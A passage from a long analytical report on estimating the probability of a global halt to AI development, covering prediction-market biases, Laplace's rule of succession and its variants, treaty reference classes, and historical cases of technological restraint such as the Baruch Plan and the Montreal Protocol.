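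Interest narrows the dead zone but does not always close it. The rules of Kalshi's pause contract do not mention interest, and Kalshi can change its rate, so a trader can't lock in ten years of it. Many people who bet on AI also think they can earn far more than 4% elsewhere, such as from AI shares. A trader who wants 10% a year would pay at most 74 cents for the "no" in the three-year example, so "yes" could trade as high as 26 cents. If the exchange pays 4% interest, that ceiling falls only to about 16 cents.

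### Too few traders, and not the best-informed ones

By ClearMarket's June snapshot, people had traded $5,019 worth of Kalshi's pause contract, $4 of it in the previous day. Polymarket's contract on the date of Anthropic's stock-market listing had drawn $6 million by 28 October, about 1,200 times that total, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*.

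Asterisk (2026) examined thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on questions that might be useful to somebody, excluding sports and similar bets. Contracts with more trading were more accurate if they ran for at least 90 days, but volume made no statistically significant difference among shorter ones. A contract on a halt would run for years, so it belongs to the group where volume seems to matter. The median contract on risks such as wars and bank failures had $82,000 of trading, 16 times what the pause contract had drawn by June.

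Kalshi's early contracts on Covid cases show that thin markets can misjudge sudden events. They averaged $8,000 each, a little more than the pause contract. A week before the Omicron variant struck, one of them implied a 3% chance of more than 35,000 German cases in a week of December 2021, but it settled as "yes".

A thin market also gives people little reason to make its price more accurate. Suppose that in June a careful analyst put the chance of a company pause at 60%, and could have bought only $100 of "yes" contracts, at an average of 20 cents each, before the price reached her estimate. She would have held 500 contracts and expected a profit of $200. That might justify an hour of reading, but not a week of calls to people inside the companies.

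Solflare's listing bars trading by employees of the contract's source organisations, which include the four AI companies, and by anyone with significant non-public information. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is unfair to other traders but makes prices more accurate. Someone bet $32,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, just before a secret American operation seized him in January 2026. If a few diplomats negotiated a halt in private, similar bets might move the price and give the public a few days' notice, which is of little help to anyone planning years ahead.

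### What counts as "yes"

Kalshi and Polymarket settle disputes in different ways. At Kalshi, one employee enters the outcome and another decides independently. An AI agent called Harrison then checks whether both match its own answer, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*. Harrison runs on Claude, so an Anthropic model helps check whether Anthropic has paused. Polymarket leaves the decision to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on an answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority, which they would most naturally expect to choose the truth. Astral Codex Ten finds that this usually works, but not always.

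Polymarket settled its contract on a US invasion of Venezuela as "no", even though American forces had bombed the country and seized Maduro, and Trump had announced that the United States would run it. The contract's rules defined an invasion as an offensive intended to establish control over Venezuelan territory. In March 2025, Polymarket settled a contract on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States as "yes", although the voters who decide its disputed contracts had earlier rejected the same apparent agreement, which had since collapsed. Kalshi ruled that a Netflix executive who said "Warner Brothers" had not said "Warner Bros".

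Exchanges sometimes also clarify the rules after the event. Polymarket had a contract, with nearly $3 million in trades, on when Anthropic would release its Claude Mythos model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable, a more limited model from the same family. Polymarket then added that any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" would count, and people who had bet on other dates were furious, according to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos*.

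Mistakes by a market's judges matter more for a halt than for most events, because a halt is rare and weaker agreements are much more common. Suppose a halt has a 2% chance by some date, and a weaker deal, such as a cap on training runs far above present sizes, has a 20% chance. Suppose the judges would recognise a real halt 90% of the time and mistake a weaker deal for one 15% of the time. The chance of a "yes" is then 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 4.8%, and more than 60% of that comes from deals that are not halts. Stricter rules would reduce those mistakes, but they would also make the judges more likely to reject a real halt over a technicality. For instance, two governments might stop development and admit inspectors without signing anything legally binding.

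### Dollars that are worth less

A trader cares about what a dollar will buy in the world where she receives it. Suppose she gives a halt a 5% chance and believes that half of the futures without a halt end in a catastrophe that makes money useless before the contract settles. Money she keeps in the bank is then worth something in every future with a halt but in only half of the others. She should therefore pay up to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or 9.5 cents rather than 5, for a "yes" contract that pays $1 if a halt happens.

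An optimist might pay a similar price for a different reason. If AI will make everyone rich unless governments stop it, an extra dollar matters more in a future with a halt. A halt would also wipe out much of the wealth of investors in AI companies, so they might buy "yes" as insurance and accept a price above the true odds, as people do when they insure a house.

These motives all push the price of a halt above its probability. A contract on human extinction would be biased in the opposite direction, because nobody could collect on a "yes". The size of the bias in a halt contract depends on who trades, so nobody can measure it without an actual market. This bias and the cost of waiting make a long-dated price on a halt easier to defend as an upper limit than as an estimate, though a thin market can err in either direction.

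### Shorter contracts and conditional ones

An exchange could replace one ten-year contract with a new one-year contract every January. At a true probability of 1%, the cost of waiting could then raise the price of "yes" to about 5 cents instead of 33. But a contract for 2027 gives no information about 2034, and buyers of a 2034 contract opened now would again have to wait. The exchange could instead list a contract that settles next year on the long contract's price at that time. Traders would get their money back within a year, but they would be forecasting other traders' opinions, which would still contain the distortions described above.

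Markets could also list contracts on steps a halt would need, such as American and Chinese inspectors' first visits to each other's data centres. These could settle sooner and draw more trades. As with a contract on a signed treaty, their prices would mostly set an upper limit on the odds of a halt.

A *conditional market* is more useful to campaigners. In this kind of market, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the stakes if a stated condition is not met. One such market could show the odds of a halt if a developer stops all frontier training for a year, and another could show the odds if none does. The difference between them might seem to measure how much company pauses help.

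Astral Codex Ten calls the flaw in this reasoning fatal. Something else may cause both the condition and the outcome. Suppose that an AI disaster has a 20% chance. If it happens, a year-long company pause has a 50% chance and a halt 10%. If it doesn't, the pause has a 5% chance and a halt 1%. Suppose also that the pause itself has no effect on governments. The probability of a halt given a company pause is then

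(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 7.4%,

while without a pause it is about 2.0%. Traders who knew all this would price the two markets more than five points apart, and a campaigner would conclude that a pause more than triples the odds of a halt. In fact it does nothing.

To fix this, Astral Codex Ten proposes a second pair of markets, where people bet on what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. By then, everyone will know whether the disaster has happened. If it has, both conditional prices will be 10%, and if it hasn't, both will be 1%. Today's forecast of each is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, so the false difference disappears.

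The proposal works best for elections, which have a known date. A company can pause on any day, and its executives may act on an incident that outsiders have not heard of, in which case the market price just before the pause will not reflect it. Conditional markets are also likely to attract less trading than ordinary ones. Metaculus has offered conditional questions for years, but Asterisk reports that few of the people who might use the answers have done so. In the example, the condition fails 86% of the time, so a trader who bets on what would follow a company pause will probably wait years and then just get her money back.

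## How can a probability be given to something that has never happened?

Neither a crowd's median forecast nor a market price shows how the probability was derived. Forecasters can show their reasoning if they start from a base rate, but the base rate for a global halt is zero. That zero should not be used as a forecast, because every unprecedented event had a base rate of zero until it happened. A forecaster who starts at exactly zero can also never revise the estimate, because updating on evidence means multiplying the old odds by some factor.

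### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an alternative in the 18th century. He asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning can be applied to a halt in AI development.

1. Assume that every year has the same chance *p* of bringing a halt, and that nobody knows *p*.
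2. Before looking at the record, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
3. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* years without a halt is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1).
4. By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* years without a halt is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
5. Divide the result of step 4 by that of step 3. If *n* years have already passed without a halt, the chance that the next *m* also will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of a halt in those *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

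The chance of a halt in the coming year alone is 1/(*n* + 2), as if the forecaster had seen two extra years, one with a halt and one without.

In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three full years have passed since then, so *n* = 3, and the chance of a halt in the next four years is 4/(3 + 4 + 1) = 50%. If we count instead from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which historians usually treat as the start of the field of AI, *n* = 70 and the chance is 4/(70 + 4 + 1), or about 5%.

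Both calculations use the same formula. With no halts to count, the only data is the length of the period, so the choice of start date determines the answer. After *n* years without a halt, the rule gives an even chance that the next *n* + 1 years will also pass without one. That means four more years if the count starts in 2023, and 71 more if it starts in 1956.

Tom Davidson suggests in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* that the count should start when the event becomes significantly more likely. By that standard, 2023 is a better starting date than 1956, when hardly anyone wanted governments to stop AI. Yet it gives the less believable answer. Before any evidence comes in (*n* = 0), the rule gives a 50% chance that the event happens in the first year and a 75% chance that it happens within three. On the day the open letter appeared, the rule would therefore have given a 75%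 chance that the world would halt AI development by March 2026. Three years without a halt are too few to correct such an implausibly high starting estimate. Even if the true chance were 63% a year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of three years in a row without a halt.

Davidson recommends averaging the answers from several plausible start dates when none stands out. The plain average here is 28%. He also mentions giving more weight to start dates whose rules assigned a higher probability to the record so far. The 1956 rule gave a 1/71 chance of 70 years without a halt, whereas the 2023 rule gave a 1/4 chance of three such years, so nearly 95% of the weight goes to 2023 and the average rises to 48%. This weighting makes the answer worse, because the 2023 rule gets more weight only for having been tested over fewer years.

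### Three repairs that don't go far enough

The choice of unit also matters. Counting in months, the three years since the letter become 36 trials and the next four years 48, so the chance of a halt in those four years is 48/85, or 56%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain why in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. A forecaster who counts in years gives a 50% chance to the first year, and one who counts in months gives 50% to the first month, so they begin with different beliefs. Their version works in continuous time and gives the same answer in every unit. After *T* years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next *t* years is 1 − 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For the next four years, that gives 57% if the count starts in 2023 and 5.4% if it starts in 1956. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula does badly when the event is likely to take a long time and the observation period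 is short, as with a halt counted from 2023.

Step 2 of Laplace's reasoning is a choice of starting belief, and others are possible. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to values of *p* near 0 and near 1, on the idea that many events are either almost certain or almost impossible. In effect, the forecaster adds half an imaginary halt and half an imaginary quiet year instead of one of each, so real quiet years lower her estimate faster. The chance for the next year is 0.5/(*n* + 1), and the chance over the next four years is 33% from 2023 and 2.7% from 1956. These four-year chances are lower than Laplace's, but they still differ by a factor of twelve, and the chance for the first year is still 50%.

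Both priors imply that a halt will eventually happen, because neither gives any weight to the possibility that *p* is exactly zero. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers and two co-authors, 2023) traces a variant that Haldane, a biologist, proposed in 1932 to fix this. The forecaster starts with a 50% belief that a halt can never happen and spreads the rest evenly over the possible values of *p*, as Laplace did. After *n* years without a halt, her belief in "never" has risen to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Counting from 2023, it stands at 80%, and the chance of a halt in the next four years is 20% × 50% = 10%. Counting from 1956, it stands at 98.6%, and the chance is 0.07%. Haldane's rule lowers the 2023 figure to one a reasonable person might give, but it pushes the 1956 figure far below that, so the start date matters even more than under the other two priors.

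### Semi-informative priors

All these rules suit a forecaster who knows only the record. Laplace remarked that anyone who understood the motions of the solar system should be far more confident that the sun will rise than his formula suggests. People also know a good deal about treaties and governments, and *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) offers a way to include such knowledge. The report estimates when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost.

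Davidson treats Laplace's rule as one member of a family with four adjustable inputs: when the count starts, what counts as a trial, how likely success is on the first trial, and the number of "virtual successes", which sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses one virtual success and Jeffreys' uses half of one, and Davidson prefers values in that range. He tried other values on an event with a first-year chance of 1/100. With a tenth of a virtual success, 50 years of failure cut the estimate to 1/600. He finds this drop far too large, since 50 years of failure would not be very surprising. With ten virtual successes, 100 years of failure lower the estimate only to 1/110.

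The result depends most on the chance assigned to the first trial. If that chance is 1/*N*, with one virtual success, then after *n* years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2. Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20% using Laplace's rule counted from 1956, and at 4% using a first-year chance of 1/300. The table applies the same formula to a halt in the next four years.

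| First-year chance | Counting from 2023 | Counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 50% | 5.3% |
| 1/20 | 15% | 4.3% |
| 1/50 | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| 1/100 | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| 1/300 | 1.3% | 1.1% |

The start date matters less as the first-year chance falls. Someone who didn't expect a halt soon learns little from not seeing one, whether she has waited three years or 70. The main disagreement is then about how hard a halt is to achieve, which is a question about politics.

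Davidson also adjusts for very early start dates, such as 5000 BC, by giving ancient years less weight, in proportion to how much technological or economic progress they contained. Counting every year as a full trial would make AGI seem very unlikely. One could likewise weight the years since 1956 by how seriously governments were discussing limits on AI. The 67 years before the open letter might then count as one or two trials, and the estimate would be close to the one in the 2023 column.

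One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer of the framework, objected that a "first trial" isn't clear-cut and can't have a sensible probability. The objection is fair for a halt, since nobody can say what trying for one in the first year would consist of. A forecaster can instead estimate how likely a halt was within 20 years of the first serious calls for it, and work backwards. If she says 10%, then 20/(*N* + 19) = 0.1, so *N* is 181, and the chance over the next four years is about 2%.

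### When the yearly chance is not constant

Every formula so far assumes that *p* stays the same from year to year. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his framework, and the assumption fails in several ways for a halt.

The chance of a halt may have changed already. If a halt was nearly impossible before governments noticed AI, the decades without one before 2023 provide almost no evidence about the 2030s. The chance may also change at predictable times. With Trump in office until January 2029, it is low for about the first two of the next four years and depends on his successor for the other two. A forecaster can still work with a varying chance if she knows its average over the years ahead, but she can't learn that from the historical record.

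A halt also takes several steps, which must happen in order. Davidson tested models of AGI in which researchers must complete a similar series of stages. In these models the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, which is why he thinks assuming a constant yearly chance makes little difference. Only three years have passed since the open letter, so the simple model still overstates the chance of a halt.

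Finally, a halt may no longer be possible after superintelligence exists, or once dangerous training becomes cheap enough to hide. None of these formulas has an end date, so over a long enough period they all include the chance of a halt after that point. If the first-year chance is 1/100, the count starts from 2023 and a halt becomes impossible after 2040, the probability of ever getting one is 14/116, or 12%.

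### Which past events count?

Davidson replaces the arbitrary first-year chance with an estimate based on several reference classes. He lists classes that seem relevant, derives a first-trial chance from each, and weights each by how closely it resembles the event. For AGI he used four, including unsolved mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about one in 170 each year. He considers the arguments from all four classes fairly weak.

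Three obvious classes for a halt are arms-control treaties, bans on profitable technologies and agreements between hostile powers. Treaty collections don't sort agreements this way, so the counts in the table come from lists made by hand. The counts cover 1957 to 2026 unless the row gives other dates. The arms-control row includes treaties signed by both Washington and Moscow that limit weapons or military activity, from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to New START in 2010. It leaves out amendments, transparency agreements such as Open Skies, and deals that were not treaties. The three bans are the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants and the Minamata Convention on mercury. The last column uses Sevilla and Erdil's formula for *S* past events in *T* years, 1 − (1 + 4/*T*)^−(*S* + 1), which works even when *S* is zero.

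| Reference class | Count | Per decade | Chance of at least one more in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-control treaties signed by Washington and Moscow | 20 | 2.9 | 69% |
| The same, 1997–2026 only | 2 | 0.7 | 31% |
| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow alone | 9 | 1.3 | 43% |
| Arms-control treaties that the US and China both signed when they were new | 3 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Global bans on profitable products that the US and China both signed or joined | 3 | 0.4 | 20% |
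| Arms-control treaties between the US and China alone | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The estimates range from 5% to 69%, and a reader could defend any of them. The arms-control rate is the least reliable, because it fell sharply after the Cold War. Washington and Moscow signed 18 arms-control treaties in the 40 years to 1996. At that rate, they would have signed 13 or 14 more by now, but they have signed two.

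These percentages are not yet forecasts about AI. The 20% chance that governments ban a profitable product in the next four years is for any such product, not AI in particular. Davidson meets the same problem when he uses the history of transformative technologies, and he treats their combined rate as a ceiling on the chance of AGI. To get an estimate rather than a ceiling, suppose AI is one of ten candidate subjects for such a treaty. The first-year chance is then about 1/35 if the class is all arms-control treaties and 1/233 if it is bans on profitable products. Counting from 2023, the chance over the next four years is 9.8% using all arms-control treaties, 2.6% using only those since 1997, and 1.7% using bans on profitable products.

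The figure of ten is a guess. If AI is already one of three leading subjects, which is arguable after two presidential summits in a single autumn, the 9.8% estimate rises to 24% and the 1.7% estimate to 5.3%. The estimates could also be too high, because most of the treaties in the table asked for much less than a halt would. The closest precedent would be a verified stop to the development of a profitable general-purpose technology, and there has never been one.

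### Is there a right class?

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of events for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class, global halts to AI development, has no members. Wider classes provide more data, but their cases are less similar to an AI halt, so choosing how wide a class to use requires judgment.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every account of probability that guides what people should believe faces a version of this problem, although it had long been thought to affect only accounts that define probability as frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts to base it on. The accounts that avoid the problem do so by placing almost no constraint on anyone's beliefs. Hájek proposes treating all probability as conditional. "The chance of a halt,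 given that it is an arms-control treaty" and "the chance of a halt, given that it is a ban on a profitable technology" are then different quantities, and neither is the unconditional chance of a halt. He grants that this leaves a practical problem, since a person who has to act must still choose what to condition on.

The law professor Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that people choose between reference classes as statisticians choose between models, with a criterion that rewards fit to past data and penalises complexity. According to a University of Kent blog post about his paper, this at least lets practitioners choose consistently. But his method needs a record in which outcomes vary, and no global halt has ever happened. One could in principle apply it to a list of every proposed international ban, successful or not, but histories record the treaties that governments signed far more fully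 than the ones they ignored. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for somebody who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case.

The best reply to Hájek is that a forecaster doesn't need a single correct reference class. A halt belongs to all of these classes, so each rate is evidence about it, and she can combine the rates using weights that she states openly. The weights are still judgments, but other people can check them by applying them to other proposed bans, such as one on autonomous weapons, and seeing whether they predict more treaties than governments sign. If two forecasters still disagree, they can identify which class they weight differently. A forecaster who gives 80% of the weight to the 1.7% from product bans and 20% to the 9.8% from arms control gets 3.3%, and someone who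 reverses the weights gets 8.2%, a much smaller gap than the one between 5% and 50%.

### Do signed treaties work?

These counts only measure whether a treaty was signed, but a halt must also stop development. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties and pooled the 82 of higher quality. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues showed no measurable effect.

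*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found one design choice that might help treaties outside trade and finance, which was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms made no detectable difference. Halt proposals rely heavily on inspections, but on this evidence the sanctions in MIRI's draft may matter more than its monitoring. Poirier and Hoffman also found hints that treaties do better when fewer countries negotiate them, which favours a deal that starts with two countries. The effects they found were larger at signing than at ratification or entry into force. They suspect that negotiating and signing change how governments behave, although governments may also sign treaties that require only what they already planned to do.

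Turning these findings into a failure rate and multiplying it into the odds of a halt would be a mistake. The findings are expressed as Z-statistics, which measure how clearly a study can distinguish an effect from chance, not how big the effect is. A treaty that works can therefore look useless if there is little data on it. The findings also cover only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, the closest precedent for a verified deal between rivals.

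The hand-made list gives a rougher test for those. Of the 20 arms-control treaties, 17 took effect and 11 still bind both countries. Those 11 mostly forbid things that neither side badly wanted, such as bases in Antarctica or nuclear weapons on the seabed. Five of the treaties that took effect limited the two countries' nuclear missiles, warheads or missile defences, and all five have ended. They lasted between 8 and 31 years, with a median of 15. Moscow admitted breaking one of them, and Washington accused it of breaking another. Still, four of the five lasted longer than the ten years for which the agreement in *AI 2040* has to delay superintelligence.

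## What do past cases of technological restraint suggest?

A count of treaties gives a ban on military bases in Antarctica as much weight as a limit on missile defences, although governments gave up far more by agreeing to the second. It also leaves out technologies that people dropped without a treaty and proposed treaties that nobody signed. Forecasters can learn more by comparing individual cases on the features that matter for AI.

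### Two surveys of abandoned technologies

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought their development inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In a case involving AI, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas says his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which he still has to investigate.

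*The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, another version of the essay, concludes that the record should make people "slightly more optimistic" about restraint. States that held back on their own often faced a long, uncertain path to the technology, with no profitable products along the way. In other cases, a single institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. The essay finds these features weak or missing in AI.

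AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, applies a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and held back because of harm to others. The group has investigated three cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for them. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but scientists and environmental groups have opposed even the preliminary experiments. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved $1–10 trillion during the Covid pandemic. The third case is nuclear power, where some countries forgo $1–10 billion a year.

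No global treaty bans any of the three technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes the restraint to social norms backed by enforceable rules. Regulators, for instance, tend to refuse approval because they take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. But norms differ between countries, and France kept building reactors after Italy had given them up. A global halt to AI could not allow such exceptions, because a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas the danger from nuclear plants grows roughly in proportion to their number.

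### Seven cases compared

The table compares seven well-known cases with a halt to AI. The last column is measured from the first prominent proposal, which others might date differently in some cases.

| Case | Value given up | Main actors | Checking | Visible harm beforehand | Substitute | Proposal to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | The most powerful weapon of its time | 2 governments | Hard | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | 1944, never agreed |
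| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Little | 3 governments | Easy | Fallout from tests | Underground tests | 1954–1963 (9 years) |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The bomb, for countries without one | Dozens of governments | Moderate | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Protection by nuclear-armed allies | 1958–1968 (10 years) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little, in most armies' view | 2 or 3 governments | Very hard | Little | Nuclear weapons | 1968–1972 (4 years) |
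| Montreal Protocol | Products worth a few billion dollars a year | A few large chemical companies | Fairly easy | Ozone hole | Replacement chemicals | 1974–1987 (13 years) |
| Human cloning | Little | Any advanced fertility clinic | Hard | Only in cloned animals | IVF | 1997, no global treaty |
| German nuclear power | Over a fifth of electricity | 1 government | Very easy | Chernobyl | Coal, gas, wind, solar | 1986–2002 (16 years) |
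| Halt to AI | Possibly more than all of these | 2 governments, a few companies | Chips moderate, software hard | Cyberattacks by AI agents | Existing and narrow AI | 2023– |

The four global treaties required the leading powers to give up little. After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground and carried out more of them than before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep theirs. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because the United States had nuclear weapons. DuPont, the largest maker of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that destroy ozone, expected to sell the replacements. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a halt to AI would require the two leading countries to stop first.

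Only the Baruch Plan would have taken a decisive technology from the countries best placed to use it. In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could veto the punishment of violators.

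*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up little in the early stages and could withdraw with little loss. Moscow wanted all bombs destroyed within three months, with each country punishing violators under its own laws. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments set up in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed.

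Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined" because mistrust was growing, American and Soviet interests conflicted around the world, and by mid-1946 Washington was negotiating only for propaganda. If they are right, a better draft would not have saved the plan. They also warn that this is one episode, that a single large shock might have changed its course, and that the events along the way are more instructive than the outcome. It is encouraging that a scheme that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, though it took a world war and the destruction of two cities to bring that about. The dispute over the order of steps would probably recur with AI, since a freeze would lock in China's lag behind the United States.

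Governments find it easier to ban what they can check from a distance. Fallout from an atmospheric nuclear test drifts across borders, where other countries can detect it. In 1963 they could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake without visiting the site. Moscow offered two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal. CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China within about a year, and emissions then fell.

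The governments that signed the Biological Weapons Convention had no way to check that others were complying. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing, employing tens of thousands of people, many in laboratories disguised as civilian ones. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. A secret AI training run would probably leave even less evidence, because it need not harm anyone while it is under way.

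Large clusters of AI chips are easier to find than germs, but finding one does not show what it is used for. AI Impacts notes that a data centre that trains an AI may be hard to tell apart from one that updates a search engine. Inspectors would have to look closely, and they might learn commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors at a uranium plant learn much less about the rest of a country's economy.

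As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being, although the United Nations never agreed on a binding ban. National laws and medical norms have been enough to prevent it because clinics have little to gain from cloning people. Nearly every government opposed cloned babies, but the talks on a ban failed because some, including the United States, also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. Governments that all opposed superintelligence could likewise disagree over which training runs to forbid.

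Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, extended its reactors' lives in 2010 and returned to a faster phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last reactors closed in 2023. An American moratorium on AI could be just as unstable. Germany's exit also did not persuade France or China to follow.

The four global treaties took between four and 13 years from proposal to signature. Counting from the open letter of March 2023, the same delays would put the signing of an AI treaty between 2027 and 2036. These delays come only from proposals that succeeded, so they don't indicate how likely a proposal is to succeed. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is as likely as not to be automated by the end of 2028. Of the four treaties, only the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed quickly enough that the same delay would produce an AI treaty before then, and it included no inspections.

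### Turning an analogy into a number

Someone who says that AI is like nuclear weapons has not yet made a forecast. To get one, a forecaster can start from a base rate and adjust it for each feature in which AI differs from the usual case. The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Then

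new odds = old odds × m₁ × m₂ × m₃ …

Each multiplier *m* is the share of successful proposals that had the feature, divided by the share of failed proposals that had it. A feature twice as common among successes as among failures doubles the odds of success.

The table has six international cases. Four ended in a binding global treaty and two, the Baruch Plan and human cloning, did not. All four successes had a substitute, while one of the two failures did not. Taken literally, this would mean a treaty is impossible without a substitute, but six cases are too few to support that conclusion. As in Laplace's rule, the forecaster can add one imaginary case with the feature and one without it to each group. The share of cases lacking a substitute then becomes 1/6 for the successes and 2/4 for the failures, so the multiplier for having no substitute is 1/3. The same method gives 0.44 for being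 hard to check and 1.33 for visible harm beforehand.

These multipliers depend heavily on how individual cases are classified. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts here as moderately easy to check, but that is debatable, because Iraq had joined it and still hid a weapons programme until 1991. Moving the treaty to the hard-to-check group would raise the multiplier from 0.44 to 0.67, increasing the odds by about half.

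Suppose two forecasters both start from a 10% chance that governments sign an arms-control treaty on AI within four years. This is a rough estimate based on past treaties between Washington and Moscow, assuming AI is one of ten candidate subjects. Each forecaster then judges how a halt differs from an ordinary arms-control treaty.

| Feature | Hopeful forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
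| Value given up | × 1/2 | × 1/5 |
| Number of actors | × 2 | × 1 |
| Ease of checking | × 1 | × 1/2 |
| Visible harm | × 1.5 | × 1 |
| Substitutes | × 1 | × 1/3 |
| All features together | × 1.5 | × 1/30 |
| Chance in four years | 14% | 0.4% |

The hopeful forecaster thinks that people could keep using existing AI, that only a few companies matter, that governments can track chips, and that the attack on Hugging Face has already alarmed officials. The doubtful forecaster replies that ordinary arms-control treaties also needed only two governments, that software is easy to hide, and that existing AI would not make up for a rival having a more capable system. Both positions are reasonable. Their multipliers for any one feature differ by at most a factor of three, but their answers differ by a factor of nearly 40.

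Part of that gap arises because the doubtful forecaster has counted one fact twice, since a technology is worth more when it has no substitute. If he drops the multiplier for substitutes, his answer rises to 1.1%. Both forecasters should also distrust large adjustments that rest on a handful of cases. One crude remedy is to take the square root of the combined multiplier, which gives 12% and 3.4%. This is also a judgement, but it is better than treating a few remembered cases as a large sample. Both figures estimate only the chance that a treaty is signed, and don't account for a president who opposes it or a party that breaks it.

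### Do analogies improve forecasts?

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong have tested how well experts forecast the outcomes of conflicts, first without any formal method. Their 2004 paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, used eight real conflicts that were obscure or disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a confrontation between nations preparing for war. Participants chose each outcome from three to six options. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Students were right 29% of the time, and experts 32%, over 106 forecasts.

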